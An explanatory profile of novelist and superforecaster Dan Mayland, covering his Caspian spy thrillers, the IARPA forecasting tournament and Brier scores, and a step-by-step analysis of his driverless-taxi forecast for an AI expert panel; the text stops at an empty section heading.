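# Dan Mayland, thriller novelist and superforecaster

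## His spy novels and the travel behind them

Dan Mayland is an American novelist who has written four spy thrillers about the countries around the Caspian Sea and a novel about the Syrian civil war. He also forecasts world events professionally and is a superforecaster, a person whose past forecasts were among the most accurate in a scored tournament. He had at least two novels in print by the time he began forecasting in 2014.

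Mayland grew up in New Jersey, took a history degree at Dartmouth College and began writing novels after he graduated, according to the author biography on his website, which is the fullest account of his early career. Booksellers reprint it, as in AbeBooks' *Dan Mayland*. Those early novels appear in no list of his published work. To pay the bills, he went into real estate and founded a company, which Fantastic Fiction's *Dan Mayland* names as Mayland Real Estate. The biography describes this as a brief detour, but it may have been a long one, since Carolyn Meinel, a fellow forecaster, wrote in a 2015 reader review on Goodreads' *Death of a Spy* that by his own account he had spent twenty years running the company.

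When The Big Thrill, the magazine of the International Thriller Writers, interviewed him in 2012 for *The Colonel's Mistake by Dan Mayland*, Mayland still owned a real-estate business but had stepped back from its daily operations to write. His debut, *The Colonel's Mistake*, came out that August from Thomas & Mercer, an Amazon imprint, and he was among the first authors Amazon's new publishing arm took on. He told the magazine that he had read Robert Ludlum and Ian Fleming under the covers as a boy and had come to love Faulkner and Wallace Stevens in his twenties.

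### Azerbaijan and the New Great Game

Azerbaijan is a former Soviet republic on the western shore of the Caspian, with Russia to the north, Iran to the south and large oil reserves offshore. That location makes it useful to a spy novelist. Mayland told The Big Thrill that it put the country in the middle of the "New Great Game", by which he meant the struggle between Iran, the United States, Russia and China over Caspian oil. The original Great Game was the nineteenth-century rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia. The journalist Lutz Kleveman had already used the updated phrase as the title of a book about oil in the region, and he later supplied a line of praise for *The Colonel's Mistake*.

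His interest in the region started further south, with Iran. When Cathy Clamp interviewed him about his third novel for *Spy For Hire by Dan Mayland*, he said that history and international relations had led him to Iran. Iran led him to Azerbaijan because the two share a border and a majority religion, and Azerbaijan led him to Kyrgyzstan because Azeri and Kyrgyz are both Turkic languages. He thought news reports mostly covered Iran as a Middle Eastern power, and he wanted to approach it through its northern neighbours, which few of his readers could have found on a map.

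Mayland also made his broadest political claim of those years in the 2012 interview. Asked whether oil now shaped international relations as nuclear weapons once had, he said the distinction was not so clear cut, since oil had always been part of the fight over nuclear weapons and nuclear weapons were now part of the fight over oil. But he said a strong case could be made that the struggle over energy had become the biggest foreign policy challenge, as the struggle over nuclear weapons had been during the Cold War. He thought the case was stronger if one linked energy to the fight against terrorism, as he did. He gave no date or measure for checking the claim, so it remains a novelist's view of his subject. The link he saw between oil and nuclear weapons does explain why his first book has a plot about each.

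### The four Mark Sava novels

The hero of all four novels is Mark Sava, who has left the CIA after serving as its station chief, or senior officer, in Azerbaijan. He is 42 in the first book, the same age Mayland was when he began writing it. Sava first spied for the CIA twenty years earlier, as a Fulbright scholar in Soviet Georgia, but joined its staff only after a disastrous encounter with the KGB.

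Mayland told The Big Thrill that Sava's talent for compartmentalizing his life is both his best quality and his worst. Sava keeps his CIA past from his girlfriend, has closer ties to the Azeri government than he admits to the CIA, and talks to nobody about his mother's suicide. Keeping these parts of his life separate takes a certain coldness, even towards people he loves, which in Mayland's view also makes him good at his job. The trait also suits a series, because each new book can reveal something else he has kept hidden. *Spy for Hire* explains where the name Sava came from, and *Death of a Spy* goes back to his first love.

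*The Colonel's Mistake* (2012) opens with Sava teaching at a university in Baku, the Azeri capital. Someone assassinates a former US deputy secretary of defense during an international oil conference, and the Azeris arrest Daria Buckingham, an Iranian-American CIA officer whom Sava trained. He does not believe she did it. When he goes to consult the new station chief, he finds a massacre. The story moves through Iran, France, Dubai and Washington, where Colonel Henry Amato, an assistant to the national security adviser, has a personal stake in the outcome. The plot also involves Iranian rebels, a hired former Navy SEAL and a shipment of stolen uranium. An intelligence war over oil between Iran, China and the United States underlies these events.

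In *The Leveling*, which Thomas & Mercer published in May 2013, an assassin attacks Sava in Baku's national library, and the Azeri government expels him as a security risk. The CIA orders him home, but he has received cryptic photographs suggesting that his friend John Decker, the former SEAL, has been kidnapped. He and Daria search for Decker in Turkmenistan and Iran while Chinese intelligence agents pursue them. According to NetGalley's description, the conflict is again a secret one over oil, and this time it is pushing the United States and Iran towards open war.

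*Spy for Hire* followed in February 2014. Sava and Daria have settled in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, where he does private intelligence work and she helps local orphans. Kidnappers take a boy from her orphanage a day after he arrives. According to Libro.fm, Saudi intelligence and the CIA both want the child, and the search grows into a covert war that sets the CIA against US Naval Intelligence as well as foreign forces. Mayland originally titled the book *The Tribe*.

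Richard Curtis Associates, a New York literary agency, published *Death of a Spy* in November 2014, taking over from Amazon's imprint. In the novel, Larry Bowlan, Sava's first boss at the CIA and now his employee, has died in a hotel in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, apparently of a heart attack. In the room Sava finds an oil painting of a woman he once knew. Over the next four days he returns to Azerbaijan and to Nakhchivan, an Azeri territory cut off from the rest of the country, where he comes across Russian spies, a mysterious new airfield and signs of a coming invasion. TripFiction describes the background as "a present-day Russia on the march", and the book came out eight months after Russia annexed Crimea.

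The foreign power that puts the most pressure on Sava changes from Iran to China, then to Saudi Arabia and finally to Russia. Oil is central to the first two plots, but the publishers' descriptions of the last two don't mention it. The term "New Great Game", which Mayland uses for a contest over Caspian oil, therefore fits the start of the series better than its end.

### Research by travel

Mayland researches his novels by visiting the places he writes about. According to his biography on AbeBooks, he began focusing on Azerbaijan in particular in 2005, and he made research trips to Iran before the 2009 uprising, to Bahrain shortly after the Arab Spring began, and to Georgia's Pankisi Gorge in 2013. He later worked on the Turkey-Syria border, after the fall of Aleppo, and in refugee camps on the Greek island of Lesbos. He has interviewed diplomats, spies, doctors, protesters, aid workers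 and refugees.

Several of these trips correspond to particular books. In the 2012 interview he said he was about to leave for Kyrgyzstan and Bahrain to research the third Sava novel, which involves Bishkek and Saudi agents. The Pankisi trip came a year before a novel that begins in Georgia. He was also a traveller well before he was a published writer. Soldiers once detained him in communist Czechoslovakia, and he has trekked to monasteries in Bhutan and Nepal and climbed in Peru and Bolivia.

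Mayland put some of his research on his website as maps, a glossary, an annotated bibliography and photographs, including some of the damage the oil industry has done in Azerbaijan. He told The Big Thrill that a town near the main setting of his first novel had made *Time* magazine's list of the most polluted places on earth. When readers asked whether such countries were safe to visit, he cited murder rates. He told Clamp that Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Turkmenistan, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Iran reportedly had lower rates than the United States, while Kyrgyzstan's was slightly higher. He added that he was not endorsing their governments, and that political unrest and poor health care also mattered.

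Nothing in Mayland's biographies supports the idea that he was a spy, though a few readers have concluded that he must have been. An early Goodreads reviewer of *The Colonel's Mistake* stated as fact that he was a former CIA operative, and Meinel teased her readers with the same idea. According to Meinel, Mayland's explanation is that he read books about the CIA and took his vacations in dangerous places.

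### How readers received the series

Reviewers of the Sava books largely agree about the setting but not about the plots. Mal Warwick on Books gave *The Colonel's Mistake* five stars and said Mayland clearly grasped the American predicament in Iran, but warned that most readers would find the story "baffling" until its final chapters. Mihir of Fantasy Book Critic liked a hero closer to John le Carré's George Smiley than to James Bond, but thought the minor characters thin. In an otherwise warm review, Michael Lindgren, a friend and classmate of Mayland's, admired the seedy post-Soviet atmosphere but called the plot "incomprehensible gibberish."

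The harshest of the detailed reviews on Goodreads came from a reader named Jane, who could not believe that the US government would shrug off the killing of half a dozen of its employees abroad, or that a senior official could change his name without a background check catching it. She also found no suspense and little emotion in the book. Her complaint about plausibility is serious because the thriller relies on realism for its appeal. Other readers praised that realism, but their praise is hard to weigh because several of them also said they knew little about the region. Kleveman, who had written a book on the region, was better qualified to judge, but supplied the praise for the book's publicity, so it is hardly disinterested.

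*Death of a Spy* drew fewer objections. Brian, who had followed the series, was disappointed that Daria, one of its more interesting characters, had so little to do, and he thought the ending was too convenient, he wrote on Goodreads. Paul, of the blog A Reader's Heaven, enjoyed the slow opening and the political manoeuvres but found all the characters too hard to like.

On Goodreads, Mayland's first novel, *The Colonel's Mistake*, averages about 3.7 stars out of five from some 1,765 readers, and his fourth, *Death of a Spy*, averages about 4.1 from 458. He may well have improved, as one reviewer who had read all four novels believed, but people who disliked the first book seldom go on to the fourth, which alone would raise the average.

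### *The Doctor of Aleppo*

Blackstone Publishing brought out Mayland's next novel, *The Doctor of Aleppo*, nearly six years later, in August 2020. It is a different kind of book, about civilians in the Syrian civil war between 2012 and 2016. Samir Hasan, a well-known surgeon, treats a Swede named Oskar who was wounded at a street protest. He then meets Oskar's girlfriend, Hannah Johnson, a Syrian-American who works for a development organisation. Hasan also treats a nephew whom the government regards as an insurgent. When the son of Rahim Suleiman, a secret police officer, dies in Hasan's care, Suleiman seeks revenge on both Hasan and Hannah.

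Mayland himself noted that *The Doctor of Aleppo* (2020) was a change from his spy novels. He applied Marshal Zeringue's "Page 69 Test", in which authors judge whether page 69 of a new book represents the whole. On that page, Hannah is at a checkpoint, denying to an army officer that she was funnelling American arms to the rebels. Mayland worried that the scene would mislead people who knew his earlier work, because the CIA has no real role in the story. He wrote that the novel's subjects were the ones the magazine *Booklist* had named in its review: homeland, family, loss and survival.

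In Writer Interviews' *Dan Mayland* (2020), Mayland said that the book began as more of an ensemble piece called *The Royals of Aleppo*, and that he changed the title because the doctor had become its heart. He also said that he builds his characters as composites of his own traits and those of nearly everyone he knows.

Mayland had to research this novel from a distance. According to his biography, he was on the Turkish border after Aleppo had fallen. It does not mention him being in the city itself, although one reader wrote that he had done his interviews there. According to Meinel, he spent many months just inside Turkey, observing and interviewing the teams who were trying to save the war's victims. She argued that fiction let him use stories that reporters could not print without endangering their sources.

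Critics mostly admired *The Doctor of Aleppo*. Booklover Book Reviews' *The Doctor of Aleppo by Dan Mayland, Review* gave it four out of five for both story and writing and praised its portrayal of the city in particular, though the reviewer felt distanced from the characters by the way men and women dealt with each other. Manhattan Book Review's *The Doctor of Aleppo* (2020) praised the novel's pace and knowledge of the city's geography, but suggested that Mayland could have covered fewer years without losing force. The endorsements on the audiobook listing include that review's praise but omit the suggestion.

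*The Doctor of Aleppo* averages about 4.3 stars from 995 ratings on Goodreads, the highest average of the three, though many of the longer reviews come from bloggers who got free copies from the publisher. One of them, Fareya, was lukewarm. The marketing had led her to expect a fast spy thriller, but she found a slower literary book with an uneven pace and too much medical jargon. Neila and Dana praised the research but called the characters one-dimensional. Another reader took off two stars because the story simply stops. Jill disliked all the men but thought they were well drawn, and she considered the children the best characters.

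Mayland does not appear to have published a novel since 2020. In April 2026, Book Notification's *Dan Mayland* still listed four Sava books and one standalone from 2020. Goodreads has credited him with five books at some times and six at others, but no sixth title has turned up. In 2021 he endorsed three novels by other writers, including *Roundabout of Death* by the Syrian writer Faysal Khartash.

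## How he became a superforecaster, and what the title shows

Mayland "stumbled upon" forecasting in 2014, according to the author biography on AbeBooks, when he was invited to take part in research funded by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The research isn't named there, but it was almost certainly the forecasting tournament that the office's research agency, IARPA (the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity), ran from 2011 to 2015, since Mayland's participation led to work for a company that grew out of the winning team.

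### The tournament

US intelligence agencies had failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001 and had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, those failures led officials to look for ways to get better forecasts from large crowds. IARPA funded five university-led teams to compete at doing this. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) explains that each team had its own website and volunteers, and that all the teams asked the same questions.

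There were about 500 questions over the four years, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021). One was whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before 10 May 2014, and another was whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by 30 September 2011. IARPA eliminated teams that missed its accuracy targets, and after two years only the Good Judgment Project was left. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, a married couple who are both psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the project.

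New volunteers received a little training in estimating probabilities, then entered a probability for each of dozens of carefully worded questions online, according to an account that the Society of Actuaries (2015) reprinted. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), most questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Volunteers could earn up to $250 a season, but accuracy made no difference to their pay.

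The project had between 3,000 and 4,000 forecasters in each of its first two years. Near the end of the third year, Tetlock and one of the volunteers gave a radio interview that brought in 20,000 sign-ups for the fourth. Many balked when they saw how much work it took, and about 5,000 remained at the end.

Every year the project ranked its volunteers and named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. It then put them in teams of ten to fifteen for the next season. Teammates shared articles, corrected each other's mistakes and argued over their reasoning in chat rooms.

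### How the Brier score works

The ranking depended on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

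Under this rule, exaggerating her confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. If she believes an event is 70% likely and enters 70%, her expected score is 0.21, because she expects to score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten. If she enters 90% to look bold, she will score either 0.01 or 0.81, and her expected score rises to 0.25. To lower it, she has to learn enough to justify a more extreme forecast.

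Some studies use the original version of the score, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so it is twice as high. The same 70% forecast then scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. The tournament used this version. In its second year, random guessing would have scored 0.53, and a person who always said 80% and was right 80% of the time would have scored 0.32, around the middle of the field. Doug Lorch, that year's best superforecaster, scored 0.14. According to Kokotajlo, that is close to the score from always saying 93% and being right 93% of the time.

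A forecast on a single question is weak evidence of skill or the lack of it. In June 2016 superforecasters put the chance of a British vote to leave the European Union at 23%, according to *Superforecaster*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.59 on the undoubled scale, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But nearly one in four events with a 23% chance should happen, and it takes many questions to find out whether they do.

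### Mayland's results

The only source for Mayland's ranking is his biography on AbeBooks. According to it, he forecast nearly two hundred geopolitical questions and was more accurate than 99% of the other participants, including trained intelligence analysts. The researchers then asked him to take part in more research, where he was equally accurate, and as a result he now forecasts professionally for Good Judgment Inc. The biography is meant to introduce a novelist to book buyers, and neither the project nor the company appears to have published a Brier score for him.

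The title has better support. Kris Yotam's wiki lists Mayland among the superforecasters and cites a page of profiles on Good Judgment's website, accessed in July 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, also calls him a professional superforecaster in the introduction to Reynolds's interview with him, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. FRI is well placed to know, but it is not an independent source, because Mayland co-authored its survey of AI forecasts.

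Mayland's second round is better evidence of skill than his finish in the top 1%. Among 5,000 forecasters, about fifty must finish that high, some of them by luck, and luck seldom lasts over a new set of questions. The biography gives no details of the second round. If Mayland joined early in 2014, during the tournament's third season, it may have been the fourth and last season. Malcolm Murray took that route. In Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, he recalled that he finished in the top 2% in season three, was a superforecaster in season four and kept forecasting as the project became a company. If Mayland joined later in 2014, there were no more seasons after his first, and the second round must have been some other study.

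Mayland's biography does not credit his research trips for his results. Tetlock and Mellers found that their best forecasters scored higher than the rest on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent more time deliberating and revising their forecasts. Mayland knew a good deal about Iran and its neighbours, but the tournament's questions covered the whole world, and nobody has published his scores by region.

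Good Judgment Inc, his employer or client since then, earns its money from consulting, training workshops and selling access to its superforecasters, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. It owns the trademark "Superforecaster" and still awards the title. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment wrote in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that candidates come from Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can forecast, and must answer at least 100 questions there before the company will consider them.

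Mayland's work for the company has included detailed forecasts on the war in Syria for government, private and nonprofit clients, and some of his analyses of the Middle East have been translated into Arabic. Forecasts he contributed to have appeared in *The Economist* and on the front page of the *Financial Times*. The company pools its forecasters' estimates, so even if every forecast in those papers proved correct, that would be little evidence of Mayland's own accuracy.

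### The NonProphets interview

Three fellow superforecasters, Atief Heermance, Robert de Neufville and Scott Eastman, interviewed Mayland for *The Superforecaster's Novels* (2019), an episode of their podcast NonProphets. They recorded it on 1 March, ten months after the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. According to the programme notes, they spent about five minutes on what would become of that agreement, nearly seven on how common conspiracies are in real life, and almost nine on the prospects of the Middle East. The rest of the episode is about his novels, his research, his fans and the writers who influenced him.

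Mayland's answers are not on the public record. The old episodes are no longer online, according to the notes to Telling the Future's *NonProphets Holiday Reunion Special*, although the host offers to look for copies on request. A recording would be useful because any forecast Mayland made about the nuclear deal could now be checked against what happened.

### Does the title measure skill?

The project's own account, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If their success in the tournament had been luck, their scores would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, which statisticians call regression toward the mean. About 70% of superforecasters kept the title from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected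 by chance. Among all the forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

The 70% figure somewhat overstates the individuals' lasting skill, because the project put them on elite teams after selecting them, and some of their later accuracy came from working with good colleagues. Mellers told Luckbox that forming these teams was "our best, strongest intervention" and compared it to giving people steroids. Teams in general were 23% more accurate than individuals. Help from teammates is a weaker explanation for the correlation of 0.65, because that figure includes thousands of people who never joined an elite team.

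Superforecasters' predictions 300 days before an event were also more accurate than other volunteers' predictions at 100 days. But the evidence covers only fairly short horizons, and the tournament's questions were overwhelmingly about geopolitics. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that in Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance at five years. The title is therefore good evidence that someone can forecast next year's elections, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast technology in 2040.

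### "30% better than the analysts"

The best-known claim for superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret material. IARPA ran a comparison by setting up a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts with security clearances traded on the same questions the volunteers were answering. The market price served as the analysts' joint probability. Tetlock, as quoted by Kokotajlo, says the Good Judgment Project outperformed that market by "25 or 30 percent". This appears to mean that the project's Brier score was lower by that percentage. For example, 0.14 is 30% lower than 0.20.

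Retellings have changed who was compared with whom. Luckbox reported that the superforecasters were 30% better than the analysts. A 2013 *Washington Post* column, cited on Kris Yotam's wiki, said the top forecasters were about 30% better than the average analyst. Tetlock described a contest between two pools of people whose forecasts were combined differently. The project gave more weight to volunteers with good track records and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1, while the agencies relied on trading. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the forecasts were combined rather than from the forecasters' skill.

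Tetlock added that superforecasters also beat the project's own market of ordinary volunteers by about the same margin, which the retellings leave out. So the analysts, with their classified information, may have done no better than amateurs trading on the news. This does not show that each superforecaster was better than each analyst. The wiki's editors accept that superforecasters are typically more accurate than experts who don't use statistical methods, but they warn that some sources overstate this, citing a 2023 article from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. None of these figures can confirm the statement in Mayland's biography that he personally outdid trained analysts.

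### Taleb's and Raine's objections

According to Kris Yotam's wiki, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, argues that superforecasting is useless to people who have to make decisions, and that superforecasters would have made money from it if they could really predict events.

The argument about money is the weaker one. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 and again in 2025 that superforecasters had predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions better than financial markets. People do bet on those decisions, but an edge of that kind doesn't make anyone rich quickly. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the probability in the low nineties. A 92-cent bet that pays a dollar earns eight cents, and the forecaster needs capital to place it.

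Taleb has a better case on usefulness, and a practising forecaster has conceded part of it. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision makers have trouble using the probability of one outcome on its own, because they also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it less so. Defenders answer that explicit odds, updated as news comes in, are of some help to people who must act under uncertainty. Scholars including Tetlock discussed this view at a conference session described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). Good Judgment also takes its question topics from decision makers.

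Suzanne Raine, an expert on counter-terrorism, objects that superforecasting puts too much emphasis on what is going to happen and too little on what is happening now and how people might change the future. Her objection does not bear on whether the forecasts are accurate. Conditional questions, such as how crime rates would change if a city cut its police budget, partly address it, and the IARPA tournament included some. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a conditional forecast can mislead about causes. For example, the economy may be bad after a party wins an election because it was already bad and that decided the result.

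### Competition from AI

AI systems now match top human forecasters on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's ForecastBench test. One of them ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment replied that the human scores dated from 2024, when superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, and that a sports database or climate record could settle many of the questions. Hatch added that nobody had run a direct contest on the hard cases, such as geopolitics, policy and emerging technology, where data are sparse. The complaint about old scores does not apply to a comparison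 on the forecasting site Metaculus, where ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots competed in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the humans led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Those professionals were Metaculus's own, however, and AI systems have yet to compete live against teams of superforecasters on the hard cases.

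## His forecast for driverless taxis, step by step

Mayland's published forecasts about AI come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that FRI started in June 2025. Many bold public claims about AI can't be checked afterwards, so FRI asks the panel for numerical forecasts for specific dates and sets written rules for settling each answer. This is meant to let policymakers eventually see whose expectations were accurate.

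Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published the first results that November in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They had forecasts from 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) pays all of them and gives prizes for accuracy. The typical superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the typical expert. The panel is due to run for at least three years. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported on the eighth round, the first to repeat a question from the opening survey.

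Mayland is one of the paper's 23 authors, affiliated with FRI. The only detail about his role comes from his interview with Reynolds, who mentions that Mayland has analysed the forecasters' written reasons. Reynolds doesn't say whether Mayland's numbers are included in those of the sixty superforecasters, or whether he had seen the experts' answers before he settled on his own.

The first release of the paper misreported one result, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI competes with the best human minds. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose that scenario at the end of 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained why the two numbers differ, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects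 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her answer to the survey should then be 36%.

FRI corrected the wording. Ezra Karger of FRI told titotal that the error had no large effect on the paper's main findings, which is fair, since it concerned only one of 18 questions. But correcting the text doesn't fix the answers already given. At least one panelist, a superforecaster, admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably had too.

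### Checking the wording

Mayland begins a forecast by trying to rule out that kind of misreading. The question he explained to Reynolds, from LEAP's first survey, was what percentage of US ride-hailing trips (those booked through apps such as Uber) autonomous vehicles of SAE Level 4 or above would provide in 2027 and in 2030. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car can drive itself without human intervention, but only in limited conditions or places. A Level 5 car could do so anywhere a human driver could. When FRI wrote the question, the only company offering Level 4 rides in the United States was Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

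He first made sure he and the question's writers meant the same thing by "ride-hailing". Then he considered whether SAE might redefine Level 4 before 2030, which would change the answer even if nothing changed on the roads. He looked at how stable the definition had been and decided the risk was small. He described these details as "almost legalistic", but said they can determine the answer to a question.

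The phrase "the years 2027 and 2030" in the question is ambiguous, which doesn't come up in the interview. It could refer to the driverless share of all trips in a year or the share reached by the end of it. If the share doubles over a year, its average for that year is about 28% below its level at the end, so a share of 2.2% in the last weeks of 2027 would be only about 1.6% for the whole year.

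### Testing the base rate

FRI gave the panelists a base rate of 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024. It divided the more than 250,000 paid rides a week that Waymo had announced, or about 36,000 a day, by an estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day nationwide.

Mayland checked the calculation and then asked whether FRI would work out the final answer the same way. The base rate covers only Waymo, which he considered fairly open about its numbers. The final answer also has to cover Tesla, Uber, Lyft and anyone else who enters the market, and they may disclose less. According to Murphy and colleagues, FRI will rely on credible reports, such as larger ride-hailing companies' financial reports. If it can't find any, it will consult at least three outside experts on the industry.

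There is also a problem with the base rate's date, which Mayland didn't raise with Reynolds. FRI labelled it as a figure for late 2024, but Waymo made the announcement in April 2025. Anyone who projects growth from late 2024 therefore adds several months of growth that the data don't support.

### Choosing a growth rate

Next he read up on Waymo's history and on how other technologies had spread. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end, and he judged that driverless taxis were just entering the steep part. A Goldman Sachs analysis and Waymo's figures suggested that rides were doubling every year. He looked at projections of much faster growth, and wondered whether the optimists had fully considered the factories, capital and regulatory approval such growth would require.

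His median forecasts were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, meaning he thought the actual figures were as likely to be higher as lower. He said the forecasts followed the doubling trend but didn't show his calculation. The table is a reconstruction of his calculation, with a tripling path for comparison.

| Last quarter of | Doubling every year | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
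| 2025 | 0.54% | 0.81% |
| 2026 | 1.08% | 2.43% |
| 2027 | 2.16% | 7.29% |
| 2028 | 4.32% | 21.87% |
| 2029 | 8.64% | 65.61% |
| 2030 | 17.28% | over 100% |

The doubling column matches both of his numbers to the first decimal place. The tripling column matches the median expert's forecast for 2027, which was 7.3%. The experts may not have used tripling, though, because that figure is the median of many separate guesses, and tripling every year would take the share past 100% before the end of 2030. The median expert expected about 20% in 2030, so growth would have to slow to roughly 40% a year after 2027.

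Mayland and the experts nearly agreed about 2030 but disagreed about how soon the steep rise would come. Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' ranges into a single distribution, which gave a 25% chance that the 2027 share would be below 2.7%. Mayland's 2027 forecast of 2.2% was in that bottom quarter, while his 2030 forecast was close to the middle of the experts' range.

### The pre-mortem

Before settling on a number, Mayland runs a pre-mortem, in which he imagines that the forecast has failed and asks what caused it. He did this in both directions for the driverless taxi forecast.

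Mayland thought that if his number turned out too low, the likely cause would be permissive regulation combined with a success at Tesla. Tesla already has a large number of cars on the road, and he thought he might be underestimating Elon Musk's ability to "flip a switch" and turn many of them into Level 4 taxis. If his number turned out too high, he expected the cause to be an accident followed by a regulatory backlash. He said even one year without growth would matter a great deal because the growth compounds. On the doubling path, a single flat year cuts the 2027 figure from 2.16% to 1.08% and the 2030 figure from 17.28% to 8.64%.

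After the exercise, his median still followed the trend, but he had two specific things to watch for. A version of the second happened in November 2026.

### Why he was lower than the experts

Mayland speculated that his 2027 forecast was so far below the experts' median because he had given more weight to regulation and physical obstacles. He thinks many people assume that driverless cars will spread about as fast as AI improves. He sees the process as "more like a battery", in which capabilities charge up quickly and discharge into the world more slowly. He expects driverless cars to take over nearly the whole market eventually. But a company has to satisfy one set of rules after another as it expands from city to city, and he thought 7% by 2027 was too much to expect.

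The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) supports part of this. It concluded that robotaxis were already technically feasible, but that the high costs of software development, infrastructure and scaling were slowing their spread. It forecast large numbers of them in only 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035. Some of LEAP's own experts reasoned similarly about AI in general. One wrote that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years.

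There is a good case for faster growth, though. A company can copy its driving software to every car it builds, so each new city should be easier than the last. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported in March 2026 that Waymo had reached 500,000 paid rides a week, twice its total of the previous April, and was operating in ten markets. Waymo had reported just over 400,000 early that February. If rides had kept growing at that pace, they would have increased about fivefold in a year, compared with the tripling the experts forecast.

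Regulators can also approve many places at once. In August 2026, California approved Waymo's expansion from five counties to 18. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa soon afterwards, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). More people doubt the Tesla route to faster growth. One LEAP expert wrote that Musk had been talking about autonomous driving for ages and that the results had always fallen short of his claims.

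### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Waymo's growth has since fallen behind both paths. FRI's estimate of the market comes to about 95 million rides a week. At that size, the doubling path reaches roughly 1 million driverless rides a week at the end of 2026, and the tripling path reaches 2.3 million. Waymo's year-end target was 1 million a week, almost exactly the figure on Mayland's doubling path.

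On 17 November 2026 a spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million", much the same as in March. FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* estimates the true number at 550,000 to 700,000 and describes the 1 million target as highly improbable. That range would be 0.6% to 0.7% of the market, or less if the market has grown since 2024.

FutureSearch's estimate relies partly on the distance Waymo's cars drive, which rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. State data from California are a reason to prefer the lower end of the range. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Nearly half of those miles were driven without a passenger. In September, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state,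 which was a record but only 50% more than a year earlier.

Mayland's forecast has been too high partly because he misdated the base rate. If the doubling starts in April 2025, when Waymo announced the figure, the path reaches about 750,000 rides a week by mid-November 2026, not far above the top of FutureSearch's range. The same start date would have given him about 1.6% for the end of 2027. His growth rate has also been a little too high so far.

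His forecast is still much closer than the experts' median. To reach his 2.2% of FRI's estimated market by the end of 2027, driverless rides would have to grow to about 2.1 million a week, at least three times the current estimate. Reaching the experts' 7.3% would take almost 7 million, or ten times the current estimate. The experts' figure will be closer only if the share ends above 4.75%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, or about 4.5 million rides a week.

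### The freeway ban

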